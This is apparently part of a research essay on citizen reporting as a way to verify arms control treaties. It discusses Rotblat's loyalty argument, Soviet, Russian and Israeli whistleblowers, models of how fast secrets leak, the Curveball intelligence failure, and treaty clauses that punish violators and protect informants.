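According to Rotblat, groups need their members' loyalty to survive, so small ones such as families, schools and trade unions develop codes against telling tales. Bullies exploit these codes, which keep their victims quiet too. As people specialise and depend on more strangers, they form larger groups and add new loyalties without dropping the old ones. He argues that loyalty to the larger groups takes precedence because they can give all their members greater security.

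At present the nation has the strongest claim on people's loyalty. But nuclear weapons endanger the whole species, and Rotblat thought that a common danger should unite people as an attack from Mars would. On this view, loyalty to mankind comes before loyalty to the nation because mankind is the group whose security is at stake. Someone who reports a hidden bomb is protecting everybody, including their own compatriots.

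Rotblat's step from security to putting loyalty to mankind above loyalty to the nation is doubtful, because mankind has no police, courts or army to offer, as a nation can. An engineer who believes that only a few hidden bombs stop a neighbour from invading would see the nation as the group providing security, and Rotblat's reasoning would then favour silence. The poll gives Rotblat some support, because in all six countries the people most worried about nuclear war were also the most willing to report violations. But Evan warned that frightened people might trust in military security instead.

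Rotblat put the idea more gently in *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), asking people to extend their loyalty to the whole human race without giving up their national loyalty. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't help an insider whose two loyalties conflict.

People also have obligations to their country that don't depend on how safe it keeps them. An engineer with a security clearance has promised to keep secrets, and in a democracy the voters chose the government that asked for that promise. Portnoy reports the objection that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when disloyalty is required. One reason for a government to refuse is that some citizens would reveal a lawful secret in the sincere but mistaken belief that they had found a crime.

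A person who reports a violation out of loyalty to mankind still has to give the report to somebody, and other governments may use it for their own purposes. Rotblat's examples of people punished for putting humanity above national law include Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. This example damages his argument because a rival government would have benefited, whatever the couple's motives were.

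Rotblat answered the charge of disloyalty with the legal duty to report, which he thought would remove the stigma of spying on one's colleagues. This is a good reply to the argument from obligation, because a citizen who reported a violation would be holding the government to its earlier promise to allow such reports. The American comments in the poll also suggest that many people base their idea of duty on the law.

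Insiders may find it easier to get legal protection than acceptance from their colleagues. Portnoy notes that even if a country repealed its secrecy laws, a potential informant could still fear ostracism and other informal punishment. A legal duty to report also doesn't stop a rival government from exploiting the information. That risk depends on who receives the report and whom they share it with.

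### Vanunu and Mirzayanov

No such law protected Mordechai Vanunu when he gave the *Sunday Times* his photographs of Dimona. Experts used the pictures and his account of the plant's plutonium production to estimate that Israel had enough for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. The newspaper could not inspect the plant or protect its source. Days before the article appeared in October 1986, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where others seized him and took him to Israel by sea. A court tried him behind closed doors, and he spent more than eleven of his eighteen years in prison in solitary confinement.

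Even a reporting duty written into the NPT would not have protected Vanunu, because Israel had never joined the treaty. He did not get the acknowledgement he wanted either, since Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. In his Nobel speech, Rotblat called the punishment disproportionately severe and said Vanunu had suffered enough. He also said that whistleblowing should become part of the scientist's ethos, and that reprisals were "a price to be paid for one's convictions". But a verification system cannot depend on people willing to accept such severe punishment.

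The chemist Vil Mirzayanov was closer to the kind of witness Rotblat wanted, because the Russian government was publicly committed to giving up chemical weapons. He had worked at a secret institute in Moscow that developed the Novichok nerve agents. In September 1992 he and Lev Fedorov, a scientist and environmental activist, revealed in the weekly *Moscow News* that the programme was continuing. He also gave interviews to *Izvestiya* and the *Baltimore Sun*.

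Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* urges Washington to tie its disarmament aid to the safety of scientists like Mirzayanov. It reports that the Security Ministry, successor to the KGB's internal arm, charged him with revealing state secrets. Reformers in parliament got him out of prison after eleven days, but he remained under house arrest. In March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a decree that retroactively made Mirzayanov's 1992 disclosures a crime. The decree was secret, so other scientists could not consult it. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994.

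It is less clear whether Russia had broken a treaty then in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing chemical weapons, opened for signature in January 1993, four months after the article, and took effect only in 1997. Waller points to a 1989 agreement with the United States that required each side to list the chemical weapon compounds it had under development. By December 1993 the responsible Russian office had not supplied its list. On this reading, Russia had broken a promise to disclose the work, but no treaty in force yet prohibited it.

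The prosecution also made Mirzayanov's story more believable. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, urged Russia to drop the case because outsiders would otherwise have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth.

Other insiders followed him. Vladimir Uglev, one of the chief designers of the new agents, published his own account in early 1993, after Russia had signed the Convention. He relied on his legal immunity as a local councillor, but still lost his job and came under criminal investigation.

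Andrei Zheleznyakov inhaled nerve agent from a leaking test chamber in 1987. According to a Russian magazine that Waller quotes, he did not go to the local medical unit because staff considered that almost treason, since their chief would take the blame. He later received a disability pension on condition that he kept quiet. He stayed silent for five years, then spoke out in support of Mirzayanov in late 1992 and died the following July.

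### What moved them to speak

These people all spoke, and others with the same reasons may have kept silent. Even so, most of the insiders who spoke by choice were alarmed by something more concrete than a treaty breach. Pasechnik was disgusted by his work, and the Russian chemists were angry about dangers close to home. One of them told Waller's sources that the Moscow institute released poison gas over the city through faulty filters. A violation with no obvious victims, such as keeping slightly more of something than a treaty allows, would probably alarm fewer people.

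Alarm alone was not always enough to make insiders speak. Zheleznyakov had known about the leak since 1987, but he described it in public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Mirzayanov had spoken out.

A safe way out made a large difference to what happened to insiders after they spoke. Pasechnik and Alibek gave their accounts under the protection of foreign governments. Vanunu had also left Israel, but he was on his own in London when the agent approached him. The Russian chemists stayed in Russia, where a council seat partly protected Uglev from prosecution but not from dismissal.

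Families can suffer even when the police leave them alone. Vladimir Petrenko, a former army officer, believed that a secret chemical test in 1982 had ruined his health. After he campaigned against the chemical weapons establishment, the army expelled him and took away his pension. He was 33 and seriously ill, and his wife and two small children would have nothing to live on after his death. Colleagues with children would have seen the risk to their own families. The CIA removed this worry for Chang by taking his wife and children out of Taiwan with him.

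Potential witnesses consider more than whether they will be protected from punishment. According to research by Marcia Miceli and colleagues, described in the British magazine The Psychologist, people need to feel that they have enough evidence, that their co-workers won't dismiss their concerns, and that speaking will have some effect. The researchers suggest that organisations often concentrate on preventing retaliation after a report and neglect these earlier conditions.

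The Russian scientists first raised their concerns quietly with their superiors, without success. They had no permitted way to bypass them and appeal to the elected government. When Petrenko spoke up for Mirzayanov and Uglev, the heads of his old laboratory called the staff together to vote on asking the city council to lift his immunity. His accusers said that every scientist had voted against him, while his supporters claimed that 800 of the 1,100 voters had been on his side. If his supporters were right, an official report of a unanimous vote would have made each of the many people who agreed with him feel alone.

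Waller writes that Uglev expected to be prosecuted because there had been so little international outcry about the secret programme.

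## How likely a secret is to leak and how far a report can be believed

Even if nearly everyone in a covert programme stays silent, one person who talks may be enough to expose it. Suppose that N insiders know about a violation, and that each has the same chance, p, of reporting it in any one year, whatever the others do. Each person then stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. For nobody to report in t years, all N people have to stay silent in every one of those years, and the chance of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself Nt times. The chance of at least one report is the remainder:

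1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If 300 people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report within a year is about 95 per cent. If only 20 people know, it is about 18 per cent. If 300 people know but each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, it is about 26 per cent. Over five years, the chance rises to about 63 per cent in the second case and about 78 per cent in the third.

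A government that wants a few bombs may not need five years, though. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers picked at random from lists of well-known cases. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, and about eight years or more in a quarter of them. At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so much of the delay probably came before they discovered it or after they first reported it.

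### Estimating the leak rate

Nobody has measured p for weapons programmes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American secrets that came out. He wanted to show that supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could not have stayed secret.

| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p, per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
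| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out, and he calculated p from that. With his lowest value of p, 300 people would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of exposure in a year, and with his highest, about 7 per cent. Both are far below the 95 per cent that results from a p of 1 per cent.

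His formula also differs slightly from the one above. He treats the chance of a leak in one year as a rate, which limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63 per cent, however many people know. For 300 people, this makes little difference at his own rates, but if each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, his formula would put the chance of exposure in the first year at about 61 per cent instead of 95.

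Grimes concluded that large conspiracies are soon exposed. He calculated that if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known of a faked moon landing, it would almost certainly have come out within four years. The same calculation is discouraging for arms control, because smaller secrets can last. At his lowest estimate of the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, a government could let 1,257 people into a secret and still have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years. At his highest estimate, it could let in about 21 people, which might be enough to guard a few finished bombs.

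Within days of publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out a mathematical error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had leaked falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size, including all those above, did not change.

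Other readers objected to the data. Martin Robbins pointed out that Grimes had only three estimates and that one was more than 50 times the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but three estimates are not much to base a treaty on.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes could sample only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many have not. This would make his leak rates too high. But Grimes also counted the whole staff of each institution as if they all knew the secret, as he acknowledged, which makes the rates too low. If only 300 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 employees had known about PRISM, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher, and a secret kept by 300 people would have about an 11 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

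People also talked more often than Grimes's figures suggest. Hagen lists several leaks that did not expose the secret, though Grimes assumed that any leak would. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out before Edward Snowden did in 2013. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. An agency with a duty to investigate reports might have acted on some of these.

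The Soviet biological weapons programme gives a rough check on these rates. Pasechnik defected about fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect. If about 200 people officially knew the programme's purpose, that is one report in 2,900 person-years, or about 345 per million person-years. If all 25,000 employees count as insiders, the rate is about 3 per million. These rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred and are close to the top and bottom of Grimes's range. Even at the higher rate, a group of 20 would have about a 97 per cent chance of keeping a secret for five years.

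All these rates come from places where speaking out was dangerous or had no safe channel. Rotblat's scheme was meant to raise p by making reporting legal and giving people somewhere to report, but no one knows how much it would raise it.

### Why people stay silent together

The formula also assumes that each insider decides independently, but the same pressures act on everybody in a programme. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the FBI ran background checks on the Manhattan Project's workforce, which numbered nearly 129,000 at its peak. Such screening removes many of the people most likely to talk and leaves people who resemble one another. Those who remain also watch what happens to anyone who speaks out.

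Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each weighed on between 40 and 80 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. All of these people eventually spoke up, so the same worries may well have weighed more heavily on colleagues who kept quiet.

The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses this idea to argue that a lack of defectors is suspicious only when members would have been better off defecting. Most of what a defector would lose or gain is the same for everyone in a laboratory, so p depends on the government as well as on the individual.

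Pressures that insiders share can make a report much less likely, even if the average person's chance of reporting stays the same. Suppose that in four programmes out of five, fear and loyalty reduce each person's chance of reporting to 0.01 per cent a year, while in the fifth it is 5 per cent. The average is still about 1 per cent, but the chance that someone in a programme with 300 insiders reports it within a year is about 22 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if everyone had the same 1 per cent chance. Removing the shared reasons for silence then helps much more than adding insiders. Doubling the number of insiders to 600 would raise the chance of a report to only 25 per cent, while legal protection that raised each person's chance from 0.01 to 5 per cent in half of the affected programmes would raise it to about 61 per cent.

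People can also start talking at around the same time. Grimes's model, restated in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, is "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is exactly as likely to reveal it in the eleventh year as in the first. Zheleznyakov, however, broke his long silence soon after Mirzayanov spoke. Reports are therefore likely to cluster after a government falls or a first witness speaks, and silence in the years before that is weak evidence of compliance.

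### How much one report proves

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a country is breaking a treaty. If the country is breaking it, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will report it. If not, there is a 5 per cent chance of a report from someone who is mistaken or lying. Out of 1,000 such countries, 20 would be cheating, and 10 of those would be reported. But 49 of the 980 compliant countries would also be reported. Only 10 of the 59 reports would be true, so a single report raises the probability of a violation from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

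A second, independent report raises the probability of guilt from 17 to about 67 per cent, because half of the 10 guilty countries would produce one but only two or three of the 49 innocent ones would. "Independent" means that a false first report does not make a false second one more likely. If the second witness only heard the story from the first, the probability stays at 17 per cent.

These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that an agency would gain more from reducing false reports than from getting more violations reported. Even if every violation produced a report, a report would mean only a 29 per cent chance of a violation. If the agency instead cut the rate of false reports from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance would be about 51 per cent. The absence of a report changes the estimate less, lowering it from the original 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

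The agency's initial suspicion matters even more. If it had already put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent, a single report would have raised that to 91 per cent. A false report is therefore most dangerous when it is about a country that everyone already distrusts.

### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi man in a German refugee centre came to the attention of German intelligence. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories and that he had been present at an accident that killed several of his co-workers. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. According to a CBS News report cited by the National Security Archive, he was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, a liar and a poor student who claimed to be a brilliant chemical engineer.

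He had invented the laboratories. But his story was the main reason American intelligence agencies concluded in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, after earlier judging only that it could have them. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. A presidential commission later examined the error in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report.

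Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball. The Germans would not let American officers question him. The agency's human intelligence branch considered itself only a conduit and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. Analysts could check whether his descriptions were technically plausible, and the descriptions were. The estimate therefore called him "credible", which most readers would have taken to mean reliable.

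Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and by July analysts were using it again. Another took back his story in October 2003. The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", which concealed how much of the case came from one man. The commission also found that frequent items on one topic in the president's daily briefing could look like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

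In the illustration above, four independent witnesses would raise a 2 per cent suspicion to more than 99 per cent, but one witness would raise it only to 17 per cent, even if he gave a hundred statements. The three supporting sources may not have been independent either. The commission linked one of them to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. A Federation of American Scientists page says that the group supplied two of them and may also have been in contact with Curveball.

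Some of the evidence that seemed to confirm Curveball's story would have looked the same if he were lying. Satellite pictures showed buildings where he said they were, but as one CIA official objected, this proved only that he had been there. His story failed a better test, because the pictures also showed a wall across the path he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the idea was not absurd. But once analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, almost nothing could have cleared Iraq.

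In autumn 2002, a German intelligence representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief says he passed this on but did not think it very important because he assumed there were other sources. The German officer who supervised the case told the Los Angeles Times that his service had always said the story was unproven (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*). McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, denied knowing before Powell's speech that any of its material came from a likely fabricator. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

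The same CIA official noticed that Curveball had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement than after he got the equivalent of a green card. Most early reporting schemes offered informants asylum or money, which can attract people with nothing to report as well as frightened witnesses. An agency could reduce the temptation to invent information by giving informants temporary shelter immediately but paying a reward only after inspectors had confirmed their reports.

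Curveball's story also fitted what Western governments already believed about Iraq, and Hussein Kamel's more accurate account did not.

### Hoaxes, flooding and inspection

The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes the commission's conclusion that having no human sources was better than "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies". That is true for a government deciding whether to go to war. An agency that only has to decide where to send inspectors can listen to less credible witnesses, because a lie about a building may lead to nothing worse than a wasted visit.

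A large number of liars is a more serious problem. Rotblat thought a flood of hoaxes might even cause an international crisis, though he took some comfort from how communities were learning to cope with hoax bomb calls. But the police can search an aircraft within hours, and the airline wants them to, whereas a government accused of hiding weapons may do everything it can to delay a search.

Suppose a cheating government flooded the agency with 1,000 fake reports on top of the 59 in the example above. Fewer than 1 per cent of all the reports would then be true. If the agency had time to investigate only 59, chosen at random, it would more likely than not miss all ten true ones.

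A competent agency could start with the reports that contain something it can check, whether or not they are anonymous. That would take a lot of work. Beri and Baker stress that a whistleblower office needs enough staff and money to sift its tips, partly because handling them well encourages more people to come forward.

Sifting reports may also become harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. If so, an agency will be less able to rely on documents and photographs that arrive without a witness, and will have more reason to meet the people who send them.

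A 17 per cent chance of a violation is far too low to justify sanctions, but it is high enough to justify an inspection. Suppose that an inspection finds evidence at 80 per cent of guilty sites and, by mistake, at 2 per cent of innocent ones. If inspectors find evidence after a single report, the probability of a violation rises from 17 to about 89 per cent. If they find none, it falls to about 4 per cent. Without the report, finding evidence would have raised the probability from 2 to only about 45 per cent.

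A precise inspection can endanger the informant. If inspectors go straight to a room that only 20 people knew about, the government has 20 suspects. The agency can disguise the tip by visiting several other sites in the same week or by waiting for a routine inspection, but waiting gives the government more time to move the evidence.

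## Treaty clauses that punish violators and protect those who report them

If a government identifies someone who spoke to inspectors, it can usually try them for revealing state secrets. None of the main arms control treaties in force forbids this, though several oblige governments to punish people who make the banned weapons. A national implementation clause is a treaty article that obliges states to prohibit violations by people under their jurisdiction, and often to punish violators. A protection clause forbids states to punish people who report violations, or offers those people asylum or a reward.

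### How a treaty reaches an individual

A treaty binds the states that join it, not individuals such as an engineer who makes nerve gas for a private buyer. The treaty therefore obliges each government to prohibit the activity under its own law. The legislature passes a statute that defines the offence and sets a penalty, and a prosecutor then has to charge the engineer and persuade a court to convict him.

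The commission that prepared for the creation of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) drafted sample wording for a statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty addresses its list of banned acts to "each State Party". The sample, reproduced in an OPCW note, begins the list with "No person shall" and otherwise leaves it almost unchanged.

Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* Act gives inspectors powers of entry and search, provides for the seizure of weapons, and applies to acts committed outside the country. It rules out official capacity and superior orders as defences, so a soldier who made nerve gas could not escape conviction by proving that a general had ordered it.

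Courts have applied such statutes mostly to people acting alone. In 2015 a British court sentenced a Liverpool man to eight years under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for trying to buy ricin, a plant poison, online from an undercover FBI agent. American prosecutors used the US statute against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond was facing six years in prison when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014. The judges doubted that Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault.

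### Six clauses compared

Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the oldest of these clauses and one of the vaguest. It obliges each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and stockpiling of the weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control, but it does not mention penalties. *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the necessary measures depend on each member's circumstances and legal system. Later review conferences urged members to include penal legislation, but the article has never changed.

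Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to enact penal legislation against the banned activities and extend it to their own nationals anywhere in the world. A chemist therefore cannot avoid the law by moving to a country that has not joined. Despite the word "penal", the sanctions can be administrative rather than criminal, according to the OPCW note.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, adopts much of this structure in Article III. It requires states to prohibit nuclear test explosions by people and companies on their territory and by their nationals abroad, but omits the requirement for penal legislation. This omission matters less than it might seem, since hardly anyone could carry out a nuclear test without a government.

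A year later, the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, brought back penalties. Article 9 requires members to take all appropriate measures, "including the imposition of penal sanctions", to prevent and suppress banned activities by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction or control. Article 5 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) repeats this wording almost exactly. It doesn't expressly mention nationals abroad, but a government can read it as covering them. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, in its outline of an implementing law, cited the article to justify criminalising certain acts abroad, including acts by members of the Irish Defence Forces.

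These five clauses bind only the states that join the treaties, whereas Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every member of the United Nations. The Council passed it in April 2004, a few months after A. Q. Khan's network of private suppliers was exposed. It requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also calls on governments to inform industry and the public of their obligations under these laws, which is a weak version of Lewis Bohn's publicity rule.

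Many countries have been slow to write the statutes. Figures from the OPCW (2012) show how members of the Chemical Weapons Convention stood fifteen years after it took effect:

| What national law contained in July 2012 | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for banned activities | 132 | 70% |
| Application to acts abroad | 116 | 62% |
| All the key areas the OPCW checked | 88 | 47% |

At that time, 56 members had no penalties. Another 44 had penalties but left other gaps, such as not covering acts abroad. By the early 2020s, roughly four in five members had at least some implementing law. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) offers sample provisions to governments still working on the "initial measures". The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation of comparable size to press its members to act.

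### When the state is the violator

All six clauses rely on governments to enforce them against people under their control. That works well enough when the offender is a terrorist, a smuggler or a company selling forbidden chemicals, because the government usually wants to stop them. It fails when the government has ordered the violation. For example, Soviet prosecutors were unlikely to charge the Politburo over the country's biological weapons programme.

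Resolution 1540 does not cover a scientist in an official weapons laboratory, because it defines a "non-state actor" as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

Even in a democracy with independent courts, a government minister can have the power to block a prosecution. Under the British Chemical Weapons Act, prosecutions in England and Wales for making or using chemical weapons need the consent of the Attorney General, who is a minister. The Act applies to civil servants and soldiers, but the Crown itself cannot be criminally liable, and a court can only declare its conduct unlawful. By convention the Attorney General makes these decisions independently of other ministers, which is probably enough of a safeguard in an ordinary case. But if the cabinet had approved a secret programme, the Attorney General might be a colleague of the people who approved it.

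Russian prosecutors charged Vil Mirzayanov, the chemist who revealed the Novichok programme, but did not charge anyone who had run it.

Penal clauses can have some effect even when the state itself is the violator. A rule that orders are no defence gives a reluctant officer a reason to refuse, and he may worry that a later government will prosecute him. An insider can also point to a published statute as proof that the work is illegal. The Biopreparat scientists who had never heard of the convention could not do this. Giving insiders such proof may be the clauses' most useful effect for societal verification, though it depends on the government publicising the law.

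Around the end of the 1990s, the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group working on chemical and biological weapons, drafted a convention to address the problem that a violator's own country may be unwilling to prosecute. The convention would make it an international crime for anyone to develop, produce, stockpile or use these weapons, or to order others to do so. States have never adopted the draft, which follows earlier treaties against aircraft hijacking and torture. A member state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors, regardless of the suspect's nationality or where the crime took place. Official position, superior orders and obedience to domestic law would be no defence.

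Under such a treaty, a minister who approved a secret weapons plant could still live safely at home but could no longer travel safely to other member states. A rule that high office is no defence at trial helps only once somebody can make an arrest, and a prosecution may have to wait a long time, as a French case shows. In November 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, over the sarin attacks near Damascus in August 2013, relying on the law of war crimes and crimes against humanity. France's highest court cancelled the warrant in July 2025 because Assad had been a serving head of state when the judges issued it, although they could seek another now that he had fallen from power.

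The Harvard Sussex draft could also expose witnesses to prosecution. If it had been in force when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, his institute's work on plague would have made him a suspect, and the government that took him in would have had to pass his file to its prosecutors or extradite him. The prosecutors might well have declined to charge him, but he could not have counted on that. The insiders who know most about a violation have usually taken part in it, so with a wider and harsher penal clause, more of them must incriminate themselves to report it.

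### What protects a witness

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site, but only in the presence of representatives of the inspected state, so an employee would have to disclose a violation in front of his own government. Each member also has a National Authority, which the OPCW describes as the focal point for contact with the organisation and other members. Because this is a government office, it is poorly suited to receiving reports of the government's own violations.

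The Security Council imposed much better terms on Iraq in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which allowed inspectors to interview people without Iraqi observers and to take them and their families out of the country for interviews. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for biological and chemical weapons and missiles, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix thought inspectors could hardly rule out undue influence inside Iraq. He planned to ask for interviews abroad, but the invasion began less than two weeks after he spoke.

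The low number suggests that people who have lived under a violent government remain afraid of it even when the Security Council is on their side. The other 28 may also have doubted that the inspectors would stay long. The number is not evidence that they were hiding weapons, since Iraq had almost none left.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention has the fullest set of protections. An international group of lawyers, scientists and physicians drafted it in 1997 and revised it in 2007. Costa Rica submitted the first version to the United Nations, and submitted the second with Malaysia. The convention would abolish nuclear weapons under an international agency and treat violations by individuals as crimes. Everyone would have a duty to report violations to the agency, and this duty would override secrecy laws and employment contracts. This addresses secrecy oaths like the one Israel punished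 Mordechai Vanunu for breaking.

The agency would keep a report confidential until someone brought formal charges, except where its investigators had to use the information. No state could arrest or prosecute people for reporting in good faith, and no employer could discriminate against them. Someone who suffered an adverse decision at home could appeal to the agency. A witness in danger would have a right to asylum in every other member state. The agency could also pay for important information and waive punishment for a person who confessed to a violation before anyone else reported it.

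The exemption for people who confess is a sensible answer to the problem that Pasechnik's case raises. It also gives participants a reason to confess quickly, because it covers only those who speak before the agency hears from somebody else. A government would have to wonder which of its engineers might go first. The provisions that need the violator's cooperation are weaker. An appeal to the agency does little for a jailed person if the government ignores the ruling, and asylum abroad does not help someone who cannot cross the border. Szilard gave more thought to how people would reach safety in his plan for offices where a whole family could arrive together. Confidentiality also ends when charges are brought, and the defendants may be senior officials with friends in the police.

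### The "Rotblat clause" of 2017

Mian and colleagues proposed a similar provision, the "Rotblat clause", for the nuclear prohibition treaty. It would have created a duty to report all "possible prohibited activities". A UN working group on nuclear disarmament, whose report helped prepare the negotiations, had already listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures in 2016.

The proposal's duty to report "possible" violations would usefully cover a worried technician who isn't sure what he has seen, but it would also make false reports more likely. Citizens need to know what counts as a violation, particularly if silence is an offence. The treaty bans developing nuclear weapons but doesn't define development, and a physicist who models how metal behaves under an explosion may be doing bomb work or something ordinary. Mian and colleagues quote a list from a Carnegie Endowment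 report that would have helped. It includes milling plutonium into shells or spheres, adapting a missile to carry a nuclear warhead, and preparing a test explosion, even with inert materials.

The final treaty does not include the clause. The United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), issued on 22 May, and its *Draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), issued on 27 June, contain the same sentence on penal sanctions as the treaty adopted on 7 July. Neither draft contains a duty to report violations or any protection for people who do. Conference president Elayne Whyte Gómez, who wrote both drafts, was the Geneva ambassador of Costa Rica, which had twice put whistleblower protection before the United Nations.

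*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, by Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, says only that the proposal, which two of them had made, "was not agreed." The paper gives no reason, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

The proposal's timing hurt its chances. *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that the first draft kept to areas of broad agreement from the March session and left out several controversial proposals. The Princeton group's working paper for the conference is dated 22 June, a month after that draft and fifteen days before the vote. No government seems to have promoted the proposal, either. *Documents from the nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations*, a collection by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists six working papers from states and international organisations. Judging by their titles,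 they cover matters such as principles, definitions and the need for a verification mechanism, and none is about reporting by individuals. A delegation could still have supported the clause in a written amendment or a private meeting.

Supporters of a ban disagreed about whether the treaty should deal with verification in detail. One private group, the Los Alamos Study Group, argued in the title of a paper listed by the United Nations (2017) that the convention should not include disarmament, fissile material or verification protocols. The final treaty postpones much of the question. Its members must designate a "competent international authority" to verify the elimination of weapons programmes, but the text doesn't name one. *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament* (Herzog, 2026) describes this as part of a strategy of stigmatising nuclear weapons first and building institutions over time.

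This is probably the best explanation, since a duty to report makes little sense before there is an office to receive the reports. The participating states also had little to report. None had nuclear weapons and, by Mian and colleagues' count, all but seven of the 130 already had comprehensive IAEA safeguards in force. But for the same reason, the clause would have placed little burden on them.

The parties can still add it by amendment, which requires the votes of two-thirds of them, or 50 of the 75. The amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties, 38, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify it. A country planning to cheat could therefore stay in the treaty without ratifying the amendment.

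### Protection in other fields

The usual precedent for a protection clause is Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, which about 190 states have joined. Under this article, each member "shall consider" protection against unjustified treatment for people who report corruption offences to the competent authorities "in good faith and on reasonable grounds". According to the UN's guide for legislators, a state must make a genuine effort to see whether such a law would suit its legal system. It may then decide not to pass one.

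The same convention is much firmer about punishment than about reporting. Under Article 15, each member "shall adopt" the laws needed to make bribery of public officials a crime. Under Article 39, members need only "consider encouraging" people to report to the authorities. A law based on Article 33 might give some protection to an accountant at a secret weapons plant who exposed a bribe, but it would not protect her for exposing the weapons.

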